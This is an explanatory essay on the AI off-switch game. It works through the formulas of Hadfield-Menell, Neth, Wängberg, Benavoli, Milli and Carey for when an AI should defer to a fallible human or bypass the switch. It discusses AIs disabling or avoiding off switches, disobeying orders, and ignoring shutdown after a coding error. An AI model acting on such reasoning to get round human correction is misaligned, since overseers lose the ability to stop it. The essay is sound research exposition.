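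A more important difference between deferring and learning is that an AI that defers gives up the option of ignoring the answer. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel, but thinks her answer might be the opposite of what she wants. Neth calculates that if the chance of such an error is above about 1.2%, Rob does better by booking without asking. At 2%, asking and obeying is worth about 39.7, while booking at once is worth 40. Hearing her answer while staying free to overrule it is also worth 40, because Rob would book whatever she said. Neth assumes that Alice is equally likely to err whatever is at stake, but under soft-max she would err mostly about hotels that make little difference to her.

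Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge a related limitation. In their game, the human's response is the AI's only source of further information. An AI with other sources might disable the switch, find out more and then decide for itself whether to go ahead.

### An AI that is certain

At the opposite extreme, suppose the AI is sure that U equals some number u. The incentive to defer is then

Δ = −u × (1 − π(u)) if u is positive

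Δ = u × π(u) if u is negative

Neither expression can be above zero, because the human can only make things worse, by blocking a good action or allowing a bad one. For example, if the AI knows that the action is worth 1 and the human would allow it 84% of the time, deferring loses 0.16. Deferring loses nothing only if the human is certain to choose correctly, or if u is 0 and the choice doesn't matter.

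Hadfield-Menell and colleagues state this conclusion correctly but print the two cases of the equation in the wrong order. As printed, the equation would never make Δ negative, so an AI with no uncertainty would have no reason to bypass even a very unreliable human. The version in Hadfield-Menell's doctoral thesis, *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (2021), has the cases in the right order.

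The AI therefore gains by deferring to a fallible human only if it is uncertain. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion for several models of bounded rationality. Benavoli and colleagues also consider a human who can't distinguish utilities that differ by less than a fixed threshold but otherwise chooses correctly. An AI that knows U has a reason to bypass this human only when the action's value is too close to zero for the human to judge.

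### Between the two extremes

Most cases lie between a perfect human and a certain AI. For these, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that the AI's belief about U is normal, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. They define a correction as the human overriding what the AI would otherwise have done. If μ is positive, the AI would have acted, so a correction means that the human switches it off. If μ is negative, the AI would have switched itself off, so a correction means that the human lets it go ahead. Their central formula is

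Δ = σ² × E[π′(U)] − |μ| × Pr(correction)

where π′ is the slope of π, or how fast the chance of approval rises as the action gets better. It takes three steps to derive:

1. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance, which measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. So E[π(U)U] = μ × E[π(U)] + Cov(π(U), U).
2. Subtract the value of the AI's best alternative. If μ is positive, that value is μ, which leaves Cov(π(U), U) − μ × (1 − E[π(U)]). If μ is negative, the value is 0, which leaves Cov(π(U), U) − |μ| × E[π(U)]. In both cases the second term is |μ| × Pr(correction).
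3. Replace the covariance by σ² × E[π′(U)]. This is Stein's lemma, and it holds because U is normal.

Stein's lemma follows from the formula for the bell curve's slope. If p(u) is the curve's height at u, its slope is p′(u) = −(u − μ) × p(u) ÷ σ², so (u − μ) × p(u) = −σ² × p′(u). The covariance is the integral of π(u) × (u − μ) × p(u), which is therefore −σ² times the integral of π(u) × p′(u). Integrating by parts turns this into σ² times the integral of π′(u) × p(u). The boundary terms vanish because p falls to zero in both directions while π stays between 0 and 1.

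The published proof again swaps two cases, this time those for positive and negative μ. The thesis repeats the error, but the final formula is correct in both.

Only step 3 depends on the AI's belief being normally distributed. The first two steps hold for any belief with a finite mean and show that the AI should defer when the covariance exceeds |μ| × Pr(correction).

The derivation doesn't use soft-max at all. It works for any human whose chance of approving the action varies smoothly with U, and a perfectly rational human, for whom π jumps from 0 to 1, is a limiting case. Soft-max comes in afterwards, when Hadfield-Menell and colleagues choose a particular π:

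π(U) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−U/τ))

The slope of π(U) is π(U) × (1 − π(U)) ÷ τ. This is always positive, so the human is more likely to approve better actions. The slope is steepest at U = 0, where it equals 1/(4τ), and it is close to zero where the human's answer is nearly certain.

The first term of the formula is what the AI gains because the human's corrections depend on U. The second, |μ| × Pr(correction), is what the AI would expect to lose if the corrections were as unrelated to U as lightning is. As τ grows, the human's choices approach coin tosses, the first term approaches 0, and Δ approaches −|μ|/2. If μ is exactly 0, the second term vanishes, and the AI should defer to any soft-max human, however noisy, because it has no preference of its own for a correction to override.

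### A worked example

The averages in the formula have no exact expression for a soft-max human and a normal belief, but they do for a probit human, who gives almost the same answers. Suppose this human judges the action's utility with a normally distributed error of standard deviation s and allows the action if the result is above 0. Then π(U) = Φ(U/s), where Φ is again the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given number. With s = 1, the human allows an action worth 1 about 84% of the time, as would a soft-max human with τ = 0.6.

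From the AI's point of view, the action's apparent utility is U plus the human's error. The sum of two independent normal variables is normal, here with mean μ and standard deviation v = √(σ² + s²). The human allows the action if this sum is positive, so E[π(U)] = Φ(μ/v). Differentiating with respect to μ gives E[π′(U)] = φ(μ/v)/v, where φ is the height of the standard bell curve. The formula becomes

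Δ = (σ²/v) × φ(μ/v) − |μ| × Φ(−|μ|/v)

Let μ = 1 and s = 1. If σ = 1, then v = √2, the first term is 0.220 and the second is 0.240, so Δ is about −0.02 and the AI acts without asking. If σ = 2, then v = √5, the first term is 0.646 and the second is 0.327, so Δ is about +0.32 and the AI defers.

| σ of the AI's belief | Gain from informed corrections | Loss if corrections were random | Δ | Δ with a perfect human |
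|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.16 | −0.16 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.19 | −0.13 | 0.004 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.24 | −0.02 | 0.08 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.33 | +0.32 | 0.40 |

The AI switches from acting to deferring when σ reaches about 1.07. For a soft-max human with τ = 0.6, numerical integration gives Δ ≈ −0.03 at σ = 1 and +0.31 at σ = 2, so using probit instead of soft-max makes little difference here. The choice of units doesn't affect the decision, because multiplying μ, σ and s by ten just multiplies Δ by ten.

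When σ = 1, the AI bypasses the human because, even after a refusal, it would expect the action to be worth about +0.08. It expects the human to switch it off 24% of the time but gives the action only a 16% chance of being harmful, so many refusals would be mistakes. When σ = 2, a refusal would lower its estimate to about −0.97, so the AI gains by deferring. In general, when μ is positive, the AI gains by deferring exactly when a refusal would lead it to expect the action to do more harm than good.

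Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that the more uncertain an AI is, the stronger its incentive to preserve its off switch. The table fits this conclusion, but it doesn't hold for every μ when the human is fallible. With μ = 3 and s = 1, Δ is −0.004 at σ = 0, falls to −0.02 at σ = 1, then rises to +0.02 at σ = 2. An AI that is certain the action is worth 3 expects the human to approve it almost every time. A slightly uncertain AI allows for the action being worth only 1 or 2, which is still good but which the human is more likely to refuse by mistake. When σ is larger, the action is likely enough to be harmful that the benefit of letting the human block it outweighs the loss from mistaken refusals. Δ dips in the same way with a soft-max human.

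### The toddler in the car

The formula also implies that an AI should sometimes keep the switch out of a person's reach. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible to give a prominent off switch to a toddler riding alone to preschool in a self-driving car. It is very clear what the car should do, so σ is small and μ is positive, while the toddler's judgement is poor, so τ is large. Something might be wrong with the car's driving, but the toddler would struggle to understand the problem or respond sensibly.

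For example, if μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and the toddler's judgement has a noise of s = 10, the toddler would stop the car 46% of the time, almost regardless of how it was driving. The gain from informed corrections would be 0.01, and Δ would be about −0.45, so the car would lose nearly half the value of the trip by offering the switch.

The argument depends on the toddler's inability to reason about the situation, so it wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability. But it can apply to a competent adult who hasn't been watching the road. Hadfield-Menell told Filan that a self-driving car shouldn't always wait for its passenger to respond, because the judgment of someone who has to turn their attention back to the road may at first be worse than the car's best guess. In the model's terms, a person's τ depends on the situation.

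Both examples assume that the car is right to be confident. The formula takes the AI's belief as given, so a car with a serious fault and the same confident belief would also hide the switch.

### How uncertain should the AI be?

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues studied the drawbacks of trying to solve this problem by making the AI very uncertain. They imagined a designer who knows from market research how utilities are distributed among customers, but not what any particular customer wants. Each customer gives the AI a noisy indication of her own utility. The designer can make the AI treat these indications as noisier than they are, so that it remains uncertain even after receiving good evidence.

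In their simulations, the AI produced the most value when its σ was what a correct application of Bayes' rule would give. Raising σ further strengthened its incentive to defer but reduced its value to the customer. The loss was greater when the AI had more actions to choose from, because it had to decide which one to propose. An AI that knows almost nothing about what a customer wants can ask permission every time and still be useless, because it doesn't know what to suggest. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) similarly describes how an AI that is too certain has little incentive to let an irrational human switch it off, while too much uncertainty makes it defer so readily that it is too inefficient to be useful.

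When there is only one action to consider, the losses from overconfidence and underconfidence can differ greatly. In the earlier example with μ = 1 and s = 1, an overconfident AI that uses σ = 1 when the correct value is 2 acts when it should have deferred, and loses 0.32 on average. An underconfident AI that uses σ = 2 when the correct value is 1 defers when it should have acted, and loses only 0.02. These figures favour caution, but the game doesn't count the time and effort the human would spend answering constant requests.

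Designers therefore have to get the AI's uncertainty roughly right, which Neth considers a serious problem for the whole approach. They make the AI uncertain because nobody can write down the correct utility function. But if humans can err, whether the AI defers depends on its initial belief about utility, which is presumably just as hard to specify. Neth borrows a case from Russell in which an AI has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. If the AI is confident enough in the plan and unsure enough of people's answers, it will go ahead without asking.

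Filan raised a similar worry in the interview. He called this behaviour calculated deference, because the AI weighs how much a person's objection reveals against its own confidence in the action. He feared it would be brittle if the AI was wrong about what people want. Hadfield-Menell replied that calculated deference is suitable when designers have identified what matters for the decision, as they perhaps have for self-driving cars. When they are less sure, he favours an AI that simply defers, at least for a long initial period.

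He also told Filan that building current systems as solutions to such games would not by itself meaningfully reduce existential risk. He thought the inference methods available in 2021 could not track uncertainty about human goals well enough for a system capable of posing such a risk. He saw the games mainly as a tool for analysis, and concluded from them that researchers should invest heavily in estimating uncertainty about utilities.

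## Does the result survive errors and beliefs of another shape?

The off-switch formula assumed that the AI's belief about utility is normally distributed, and its examples gave the human soft-max or probit errors. In *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game*, Tobias Wängberg and four co-authors rejected both assumptions as unrealistic but cited no evidence. Exceptions are easy to find, though. An AI about to book a hotel on a cliff may think the guest will either love the view or be terrified, and a belief with two peaks isn't normal. Soft-max and probit errors become rarer as the stakes rise, but a guest may be just as likely to press the wrong button by accident when a lot is at stake as when little is. Wängberg and colleagues therefore tried to work out the AI's best move for any belief and any pattern of human error.

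### Five numbers instead of two curves

Their human is right with some probability and otherwise picks the worse option. The probability can differ between good and bad actions, so the model needs five numbers:

- p⁺ is the AI's probability that the action is good (U is at least 0). The probability that it is bad is p⁻ = 1 − p⁺.
- e⁺ is the action's average utility if it is good.
- e⁻ is its average utility if it is bad, which is a negative number.
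- r⁺ is the chance that the human is right about a good action and allows it.
- r⁻ is the chance that the human is right about a bad action and switches the AI off.

Acting at once is worth p⁺e⁺ + p⁻e⁻. If the AI defers, a good action goes ahead with probability r⁺ and a bad one with probability 1 − r⁻, so deferring is worth p⁺r⁺e⁺ + p⁻(1 − r⁻)e⁻. Subtracting one from the other shows that acting beats deferring when

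p⁺(1 − r⁺)e⁺ > p⁻r⁻|e⁻|

The left side is what the human loses by refusing good actions, and the right side is the harm she prevents by refusing bad ones. By the same reasoning, an AI does better to switch itself off than to defer when p⁻(1 − r⁻)|e⁻| exceeds p⁺r⁺e⁺.

The published theorem has r⁻ where it needs 1 − r⁻, although its proof has the right term. As printed, the theorem implies that asking a perfect human is no better than acting at once. The corollary that compares acting with deferring also contains a slip. Its condition for acting requires the sum of two terms to be above zero, but neither term can be positive.

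Rearranging the correct condition gives a simple test. The AI should defer rather than act if

r⁻ ÷ (1 − r⁺) > p⁺e⁺ ÷ (p⁻|e⁻|)

The left side is how many times as likely the human is to refuse a bad action as a good one. Rob's belief about the hotel he is 90% sure Alice would like is spread evenly from −10 to 90. Here p⁺e⁺ is 0.9 × 45 = 40.5 and p⁻|e⁻| is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so Alice has to be more than 81 times as likely to refuse a bad hotel as a good one. If she refuses only half of the bad hotels, she has to refuse less than about 0.6% of the good ones.

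Separate numbers for good and bad actions are useful because people may be much better at accepting good proposals than at rejecting bad ones. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) describes an experiment in which people answered questions with and without help from an AI model. On 122 questions where confidence was low, one form of help raised their accuracy by 17 percentage points when the model was right. When the model was wrong, the gain was 5 points, which could have been due to chance, and people adopted its wrong answers more than half the time. Answering a question is different from approving an action, but a person who tends to go along with an AI would have a high r⁺ and a low r⁻.

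In the extreme case, Alice approves everything, so r⁺ is 1 and r⁻ is 0. Both sides of the condition for acting are then zero, so Rob loses nothing by asking. An AI therefore has no reason to bypass someone who approves too readily, but that person's off switch gives no protection.

### When the stakes affect the errors

Wängberg and colleagues claim to have characterised the AI's choice completely, for arbitrary beliefs and arbitrary irrationality. They are right about beliefs, because the derivation above never uses the shape of the belief. But the derivation does assume that the human misjudges slightly good actions as often as excellent ones, and slightly bad actions as often as disastrous ones. Errors that fit this assumption are called even errors here. Soft-max errors aren't even, because their probability depends on how much is at stake.

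Wängberg and colleagues argue that only the sign of U can matter, not its size, because multiplying all payoffs by a positive number never changes what a rational player does. This is true of the human, who knows U, but the AI doesn't know U and has to average over small and large values. In this average, they multiply the chance that the human allows a good action by the average value of all good actions. They should have used the average value of the good actions she allows, which is higher if the ones she refuses are mostly those barely worth having.

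This difference can reverse the AI's decision. Suppose Alice is a soft-max chooser with τ = 3, so she refuses a hotel worth u with probability 1/(1 + exp(u/3)). Averaged over Rob's belief, she refuses 2.3% of good hotels and approves 19.7% of bad ones. Putting these rates into the condition gives 0.9 × 0.023 × 45 = 0.94 on the left and 0.1 × 0.803 × 5 = 0.40 on the right, so Rob should apparently book without asking.

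The exact calculation weights each possible mistake by the utility lost. The loss from wrongly refusing good hotels is the integral of u/(1 + exp(u/3)) from 0 to 90, divided by 100 because Rob's belief is spread over 100 units. This comes to 0.07, not 0.94. The harm that Alice prevents, calculated the same way, is 0.44. Δ, the incentive to defer, is therefore +0.37, so Rob should ask.

Now compare Alice with Beth, who makes mistakes at the same two average rates but is equally likely to make them whatever the stakes.

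| | Alice (soft-max, τ = 3) | Beth (even errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Good hotels wrongly refused | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Bad hotels wrongly approved | 19.7% | 19.7% |
| Average value of the good hotels wrongly refused | 3.6 | 45 |
| Loss from wrong refusals | 0.07 | 0.94 |
| Harm prevented by right refusals | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Δ | +0.37 | −0.53 |

All five numbers are the same for Alice and Beth, yet Rob should ask Alice and bypass Beth. The five numbers therefore don't determine the AI's best move.

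If the human is more likely to approve better actions, both among good actions and among bad ones, the five-number formula undervalues deferring. An AI that follows it may then act when it should defer, but never the reverse. If the human instead panics and makes more mistakes when a lot is at stake, the formula overvalues deferring.

The condition would hold for any belief and any human if we replaced e⁺ with the average value of the good actions the human would refuse, and |e⁻| with the average harm of the bad actions she would refuse. But calculating these averages requires the full curve of her errors and the full belief, which the five numbers were supposed to make unnecessary.

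*On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (Dable-Heath, Vodenicharski and Bishop, 2025) uses the same shortcut in a model with several AIs. When it recovers the original off-switch game as a special case, it starts from a normally distributed belief and a soft-max human, then reduces the belief to the probability that the action is good and the human to a single probability of being right. Alice and Beth are both right 96% of the time, so this method can't distinguish them either.

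With two AIs, even the rule that an AI defers more to a more reliable human can fail. In Dable-Heath and colleagues' model, when the AIs were unsure whether their best moves depended on each other, an AI sometimes became more willing to accept supervision as the human became less reliable.

### How many mistakes can deference survive?

Suppose the human errs with the same probability ε on good and bad actions, however much is at stake. Then 1 − r⁺ = ε and r⁻ = 1 − ε. If the action's average utility is positive, the incentive to defer is

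Δ = p⁻|e⁻| − ε × (p⁻|e⁻| + p⁺e⁺)

The first term is what a perfect human would add. The bracket is the average amount at stake, counting gains and losses alike. Setting Δ to zero gives the highest error rate at which the AI still has reason to defer:

tolerance = p⁻|e⁻| ÷ (p⁻|e⁻| + p⁺e⁺)

If the average utility is negative, p⁺e⁺ replaces p⁻|e⁻| in the numerator. The tolerance is 50% when good and bad prospects balance, and it approaches zero as the AI becomes sure the action is good or sure it is bad.

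For the hotel, this gives 0.5 ÷ 41, or 1.2%, which is the limit Neth calculated. For Russell's original version, where the belief runs from −40 to 60, it gives 8 ÷ 26, or 31%. In general, if the belief is spread evenly from −a to b, and b is larger than a, the tolerance is a²/(a² + b²).

Neth argues that for any rate of misleading answers above zero, some belief is confident enough to end deference, so the problem remains even if 1.2% is unrealistically high. For instance, if Rob's belief is spread evenly from −1 to 99, he stops deferring once more than about 1 in 10,000 answers are misleading. We also can't safely assume that Alice's answers are always accurate, because Rob might mishear her, or she might be lying, deceiving herself or answering strategically. Mishearing, at least, is probably equally likely whatever the stakes, because a bad phone line garbles important answers as often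 as trivial ones.

Deferring to Alice remains worthwhile at a much higher error rate if her errors follow the soft-max rule. With the same uniform belief from −10 to 90, Δ stays positive until τ reaches about 6.6. At that point she refuses 5% of good hotels and approves 33% of bad ones, for an overall error rate of 7.9%. This rate is more than six times the limit for even errors, because most of her mistakes concern hotels that make little difference to her.

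How good the hotel could be also affects the limits on the two kinds of error differently. If the belief ran from −10 to 990, the tolerance for even errors would fall to about 0.01%, because any refusal might mean Alice missed a very good hotel. The soft-max limit would stay at τ ≈ 6.6, because she would almost never mistakenly refuse a hotel worth hundreds of units.

However, a low rate of even errors can cancel this advantage. With τ = 3 for Alice and the original belief, Rob should ask her. But if the chance that he hears the opposite of her answer is above about 0.9%, he should book without asking. A designer who models Alice's judgement well but ignores errors on the phone line could therefore get Rob's incentive wrong.

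### A human who can't tell the difference

*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* models a human who can't tell options apart if their utilities differ by less than a fixed threshold, so her errors are even more concentrated near zero. When the difference is below the threshold, she can decline to choose. Deferring to her then has two possible payoffs, each reduced by a small penalty for indecision. A cautious AI compares the lower payoff with the value of not deferring, while a bolder AI uses the higher one.

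Now suppose Alice has to answer, and tosses a coin whenever the hotel's value is within the threshold of zero. Rob should ask her as long as the threshold is below 10. At 10, a fifth of the hotels are too close for her to judge, and she gets half of those wrong, so her overall error rate is 10%. Her coin tosses then prevent half of the possible harm but also block an equal amount of good from the hotels worth between 0 and 10, so Rob gains nothing by asking.

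### The shape of the belief

These limits also depend on the shape of the belief. Under a normal belief with the same mean (40) and standard deviation (about 28.9) as the uniform one, the hotel has an 8.3% chance of being bad instead of 10%. But Alice would lose 13 on average from a bad hotel instead of 5, because the normal belief has a tail below −10, where the uniform one stops. A perfect answer would therefore be worth 1.09 instead of 0.5, and the tolerance for even errors rises to 2.6%.

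The table shows the highest overall error rate at which Rob should still ask.

| How Alice errs | Uniform belief, −10 to 90 | Normal belief, same mean and variance |
|---|---|---|
| Equally often whatever is at stake | 1.2% | 2.6% |
| By the soft-max rule | 7.9% | 8.3% |
| By tossing a coin within a threshold | 10% | 11% |

In this example, the pattern of errors matters more than the shape of the belief. But the small differences in the lower rows are partly misleading, because the same person makes mistakes at different rates under the two beliefs. The normal belief puts about half as much probability as the uniform one on hotels worth close to nothing, which are the ones a soft-max Alice misjudges. Rob should therefore ask her as long as her τ is below about 10.4, compared with 6.6 under the uniform belief. If her τ is 8, he should ask under the normal belief but book at once under the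 uniform one. So an AI that replaced its real belief with a normal curve of the same mean and variance could make the wrong decision.

### Learning the belief from choices

So far the AI's belief has been given. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, the AI has to learn it from the human's choices. In that paper and its longer follow-up, Benavoli and colleagues also criticise the human in Wängberg's model, because they consider it unrealistic that someone who errs would be trying to minimise her own utility. Game theory requires rational players, so Wängberg and colleagues had represented a human who is right with probability p as a rational player who maximises her utility with probability p and otherwise minimises it.

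The objection doesn't affect the calculations above, because anyone who errs between two options picks the worse one, whatever her reason. It would matter with three options. Suppose Alice is choosing between hotels worth 10, 9 and −100 to her. A soft-max Alice with τ = 3 picks the second-best hotel 42% of the time and practically never picks the terrible one, whereas a utility minimiser would pick the terrible one every time she erred.

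Benavoli and colleagues replace this model with a signalling game, in which one player has private information and sends the other a message. The human's message is a set of choices between pairs of options, with normally distributed errors. In one example, the AI learns how much butter someone likes in a risotto. It represents its belief as a Gaussian process, which is a normal distribution over functions. In this belief, each amount of butter has a normally distributed utility, and similar amounts have correlated utilities, so the AI can learn from a choice between two risottos about others that the person has never tried.

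Learning from choices skews the AI's belief, even if that belief starts out normal. For example, if the belief is centred on zero and the AI learns only that U is positive, the left half of the bell curve disappears. Benavoli and colleagues replace the skewed belief with a normal approximation so that they can obtain exact formulas.

They tested this in 1,000 simulations. In each, they drew a random utility function from a Gaussian process, generated 30 noisy choices from it and calculated whether the AI should act, do nothing or defer. They compared four ways of forming the belief. One kept only the most probable utility function, two used different normal approximations, and one sampled from the skewed belief itself.

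The AI that kept a single utility function never deferred. This was inevitable because an AI that considers itself certain always expects to lose by deferring to someone with normally distributed errors. The simulations therefore illustrate the theorem without adding independent evidence for it. Benavoli and colleagues conclude that designers shouldn't rely on models such as neural networks that give only point predictions. They object to the missing measure of uncertainty, so their argument doesn't apply to a neural network that provides one.

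The other three methods chose each action in similar proportions. This suggests that normal approximations do little harm here, although the methods could still have made different decisions in individual cases. The test also favoured normal approximations, because the true utility functions came from a Gaussian process. A belief with two peaks, like the one about the hotel on the cliff, could be harder to approximate.

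Benavoli and colleagues also consider the case where answering is a burden to the human. An AI without uncertainty then has a reason to bypass even a perfectly rational human, since answering would burden her with no benefit. An uncertain AI defers only if the expected improvement from her answer exceeds the burden. In the hotel example, a perfect answer is worth only 0.5 to Alice, so if answering bothers her more than that, Rob should not ask her.

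### Choices between options that don't compare

Some apparent errors may arise because the question forces a choice. Benavoli and colleagues consider a person who judges options by two standards and has no fixed way of trading them off. When she has to choose, she weights the standards differently on different occasions, so she sometimes reverses her choice. An AI that assumes she has a single utility function will treat these reversals as mistakes.

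Suppose a seaside hotel is better than a city hotel by 10 on view and worse by 8 on location. Alice gives each standard a weight of 0.5 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the two weights always sum to 1. The seaside hotel is then better by 1 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1 × 18 = 1.8, so she picks it about 71% of the time. If instead it were better by 2 on view and equal on location, the average gap would again be 1, but the standard deviation would be only 0.2, and she would pick it almost every time.

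Neither soft-max nor a probit rule with constant noise can reproduce this, because both give the same probability whenever the average gap is the same. Multiplying all the differences by ten wouldn't change Alice's choices, so her reversals don't become rarer as the stakes rise. In this respect they resemble even errors, the kind that deference survives least well.

Benavoli and colleagues recommend allowing people to say that two options are incomparable. They prove that, with this change, an AI facing a rational human never has an option that is clearly better than deferring. The guarantee is weaker than in the original game, where deferring to a rational human is always at least as good as the alternatives. If acting is better by one standard and deferring is better by another, the AI can't rank them, and the theory doesn't determine what it should do.

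### Should an AI always defer?

A referee of Neth's paper objected that an AI shouldn't always defer if it can't be sure that people's answers reflect what they want. The tolerance formula supports the objection. When Alice's error rate is above the limit, asking her makes her worse off on average, provided that Rob's belief about the hotel is correct.

Neth accepts that Rob is rational by his own standards, and that his behaviour looks reasonable to an outsider if he started with a reasonable belief. But his tolerance for Alice's errors can be very sensitive to that belief. If the worst possible hotel is worth −20 instead of −10, and the best is still worth 90, the tolerance for even errors rises from 1.2% to 4.7%. If the worst is worth −1, it falls to about 0.01%. A designer who misjudges the worst case can therefore change whether Rob asks Alice, even if her answers are equally reliable.

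For this reason, Neth concludes that the off-switch game can't guarantee deference. Deference in almost every case wouldn't reassure him, because a single failure could be irreversible and misleading answers seem common. He also thinks designers shouldn't make the AI ignore the possibility of such answers, because it would then have a poor model of human psychology and do badly at tasks such as playing Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and deception.

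Neth sees a general dilemma for attempts to prove that an AI will be beneficial. Strong assumptions, such as perfect access to human preferences, make it possible to prove that an AI will defer, but real AIs may not satisfy them. Weaker assumptions cover more AIs, but little can be proved from them. Soft-max falls between the two. It allows for human error, and the AI keeps deferring at higher levels of error than it would under a uniform error rate, but with enough noise an AI that expects the action to be good will still stop asking.

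*The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* suggests that designers might choose initial beliefs that favour deferring, especially when the stakes are high. The paper's results assume that the human and the AI both know the initial belief, which its authors consider unlikely in practice. Such beliefs would also make the AI less useful, as in Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' simulations.

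## What if the AI's model of the human is wrong, or the human knows less than the AI?

In the off-switch games so far, people made mistakes, but the AI knew how often, and it bypassed someone only when asking would have made her worse off on average. An AI can also be wrong about how people err. Suppose Rob is 90% sure that Alice would like the hotel. Booking at once is worth 40 to her, and asking is worth 40.5 if she never errs. If Rob assumes that she never errs, but 5% of her answers are the opposite of what she wants, he will ask, even though asking is worth only about 38.5. If he assumes that 5% of her answers are misleading when none are, he will book without asking, and she loses the 0.5 that her answer would have added.

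### Overruling an order

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied both cases in a game where a person gives a robot a series of orders. She knows her own reward function and chooses her orders by the soft-max rule. The robot infers her reward function from the orders and can disobey them.

If the robot's model of the human is correct, it does at least as well on average as a robot that obeys every order, because it can always obey and does something else only when it expects a better result. It obeys every order if the human is perfectly rational, but otherwise it gains by sometimes disobeying. Once it has learned her reward function, it follows only the orders that are best for her. If her choices are noisier, the robot can eventually gain more by disobeying, but it learns more slowly because each order gives it less information.

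Milli and colleagues conclude that blind obedience limits the robot to the quality of the human's own decisions. But they reached this result by assuming that the robot is right about everything except the values it is trying to learn, so they then tested what happens when it is wrong about other things too.

They first gave the robot the wrong temperature τ, so that it expected more or less noise in the human's choices than there was. The effect depends on how the robot learns. Say the robot starts out 80% confident that Maria prefers tea by 1 unit, with the other 20% on her preferring coffee by 1 unit. She orders coffee. With τ = 1, the robot is still 60% confident that she prefers tea, so it brings her tea. With τ = 0.5, its confidence in tea falls to 35%, so it brings her coffee.

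A robot that ignores its initial belief and adopts whichever reward function makes her orders most probable (maximum likelihood estimation) would bring the coffee in both cases. A wrong τ scales all its estimated utilities by the same factor, which doesn't change which action looks best. This robot is also at least as obedient to a person's first order as any other robot that acts on an estimate of her reward function. However, it discards any useful knowledge in the initial belief, and it is robust only to errors about the amount of noise. The proof doesn't apply if the person doesn't follow the soft-max rule at all.

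### Something the robot has left out

Milli and colleagues also studied errors about what the person cares about. Their robot describes each action by a list of features, such as a hotel's price and location, and tries to learn how much weight she gives to each. In simulations with ten possible actions, some robots had too few features and others had too many.

A robot whose model left out features the human cared about was less obedient than it should have been, and sometimes did worse than if it had simply followed orders. For example, a robot might know only the prices of three hotels, $80, $120 and $200. Alice wants quiet, so she orders it to book the $120 hotel. If the robot assumes that utility depends only on price and steadily rises or falls with it, the middle hotel can never be the best, so the robot treats her order as a mistake. Under soft-max, a slight preference for cheap hotels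 best explains the order, so the robot books the $80 one.

Irrelevant extra features had a much milder effect. They gave the robot more ways to explain an order, so it obeyed more often than with the correct list. With enough orders, it still learned to do as well as possible. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring on the side of too many features.

They also found a way for the robot to detect that it is missing a feature. During a trial period, the robot obeys every order but calculates what it would have done if each order had been the only one it had received. A maximum likelihood robot with the right features should agree with nearly all of these orders. If it often disagrees, it probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. With a trial period of ten orders, this robot did better than the plain version when features were missing, and equally well when none were.

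### A sign error

The test can also fail if the robot's picture of the world is wrong in some other way. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) describes an AI that can't tell a better action from a worse one and records both under the same name. Whenever the person chooses the better action, the AI counts its prediction as correct. After the trial period, it performs the worse action every time. If the better action is shutting down, the AI will ignore all shutdown orders from then on.

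The off-switch game is based on a framework called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL). Carey built several games to show that an AI in this framework can lose its reason to obey a shutdown order when its code contains an error.

In one of them, the AI can take a safe action worth 1 to the human or a risky one worth 2 − 52θ. The human knows θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the risky action is worth either 2 or −50. But in 10% of cases a programmer has made a sign error, so the AI believes the risky action is worth 2 + 52θ, which is either 2 or 54. The AI doesn't allow for the possibility that its reward function is wrong.

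The faulty AI takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because both 2 and 54 are more than 1. Learning about θ doesn't help, because the surer the AI becomes that θ is 1, the more it expects to gain from what is really a disaster. The disaster happens in 5% of cases and lowers the human's average payoff by 2.5. Even if everything else goes as well as possible, her average payoff is −1.05.

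Carey then lets the human order a shutdown, worth 0, after the AI has chosen the risky action but before the action takes effect. This changes nothing, because the faulty AI also prefers 2 or 54 to 0. If the programmers instead hard-code the AI to obey shutdown orders, the human can order the safe action and shut down any AI that chooses the risky one. She then gets 1 from a working AI and 0 from a faulty one, or 0.9 on average. If she does this only when θ is 1, and lets the risky action go ahead when θ is 0, her average rises to 1.45.

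Even a hard-coded switch fails if the AI can avoid situations where the human can use it. Carey considered rewarding the AI for accepting shutdown. If the reward is large enough, a working AI also shuts itself down, and the human gets nothing. If the reward equals what the AI would have earned by carrying on, small differences decide the result. An AI that would lose 0.01 by avoiding the switch leaves it alone, but if the AI can gain 0.01 by using the switch's parts for something else, it avoids the switch and the disaster happens.

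This failure comes from the AI wrongly valuing the outcomes themselves, not from its model of human mistakes. But *The Veto Variable* (2026) extends the point to an AI with wrong beliefs about how rational the human is, which can also keep resisting correction. The theorems of Hadfield-Menell, Milli and their colleagues don't rule out either case, because they assume that the AI's beliefs are correct. Carey objects that people want an off switch precisely for when something in the design has gone wrong. He would rather have the switch depend on a small module that is simple enough for programmers to verify, and that the AI has no incentive to remove and a slight incentive to keep.

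### Preferences that go round in a circle

An AI can also go wrong because no utility function fits the person. Suppose Alice chooses the seaside over a city, a city over the mountains, and the mountains over the seaside. When all three are available, she picks the mountains half the time, a city a third of the time, and the seaside a sixth of the time.

The AI believes that the seaside is worth 0 to her, and that the city and the mountains are worth 10 and 5, but it doesn't know which is which. It can find out by offering her a choice of holidays. Adding the seaside to the offer costs a little and seems pointless, so it offers only the city and the mountains. She picks the city every time. If the AI assumes soft-max with τ = 5, each choice multiplies the odds that she prefers the city by about 2.7, and after five choices it is 99% confident that she does. If it had offered all three, it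 would have become just as confident that she prefers the mountains, after about 30 choices on average.

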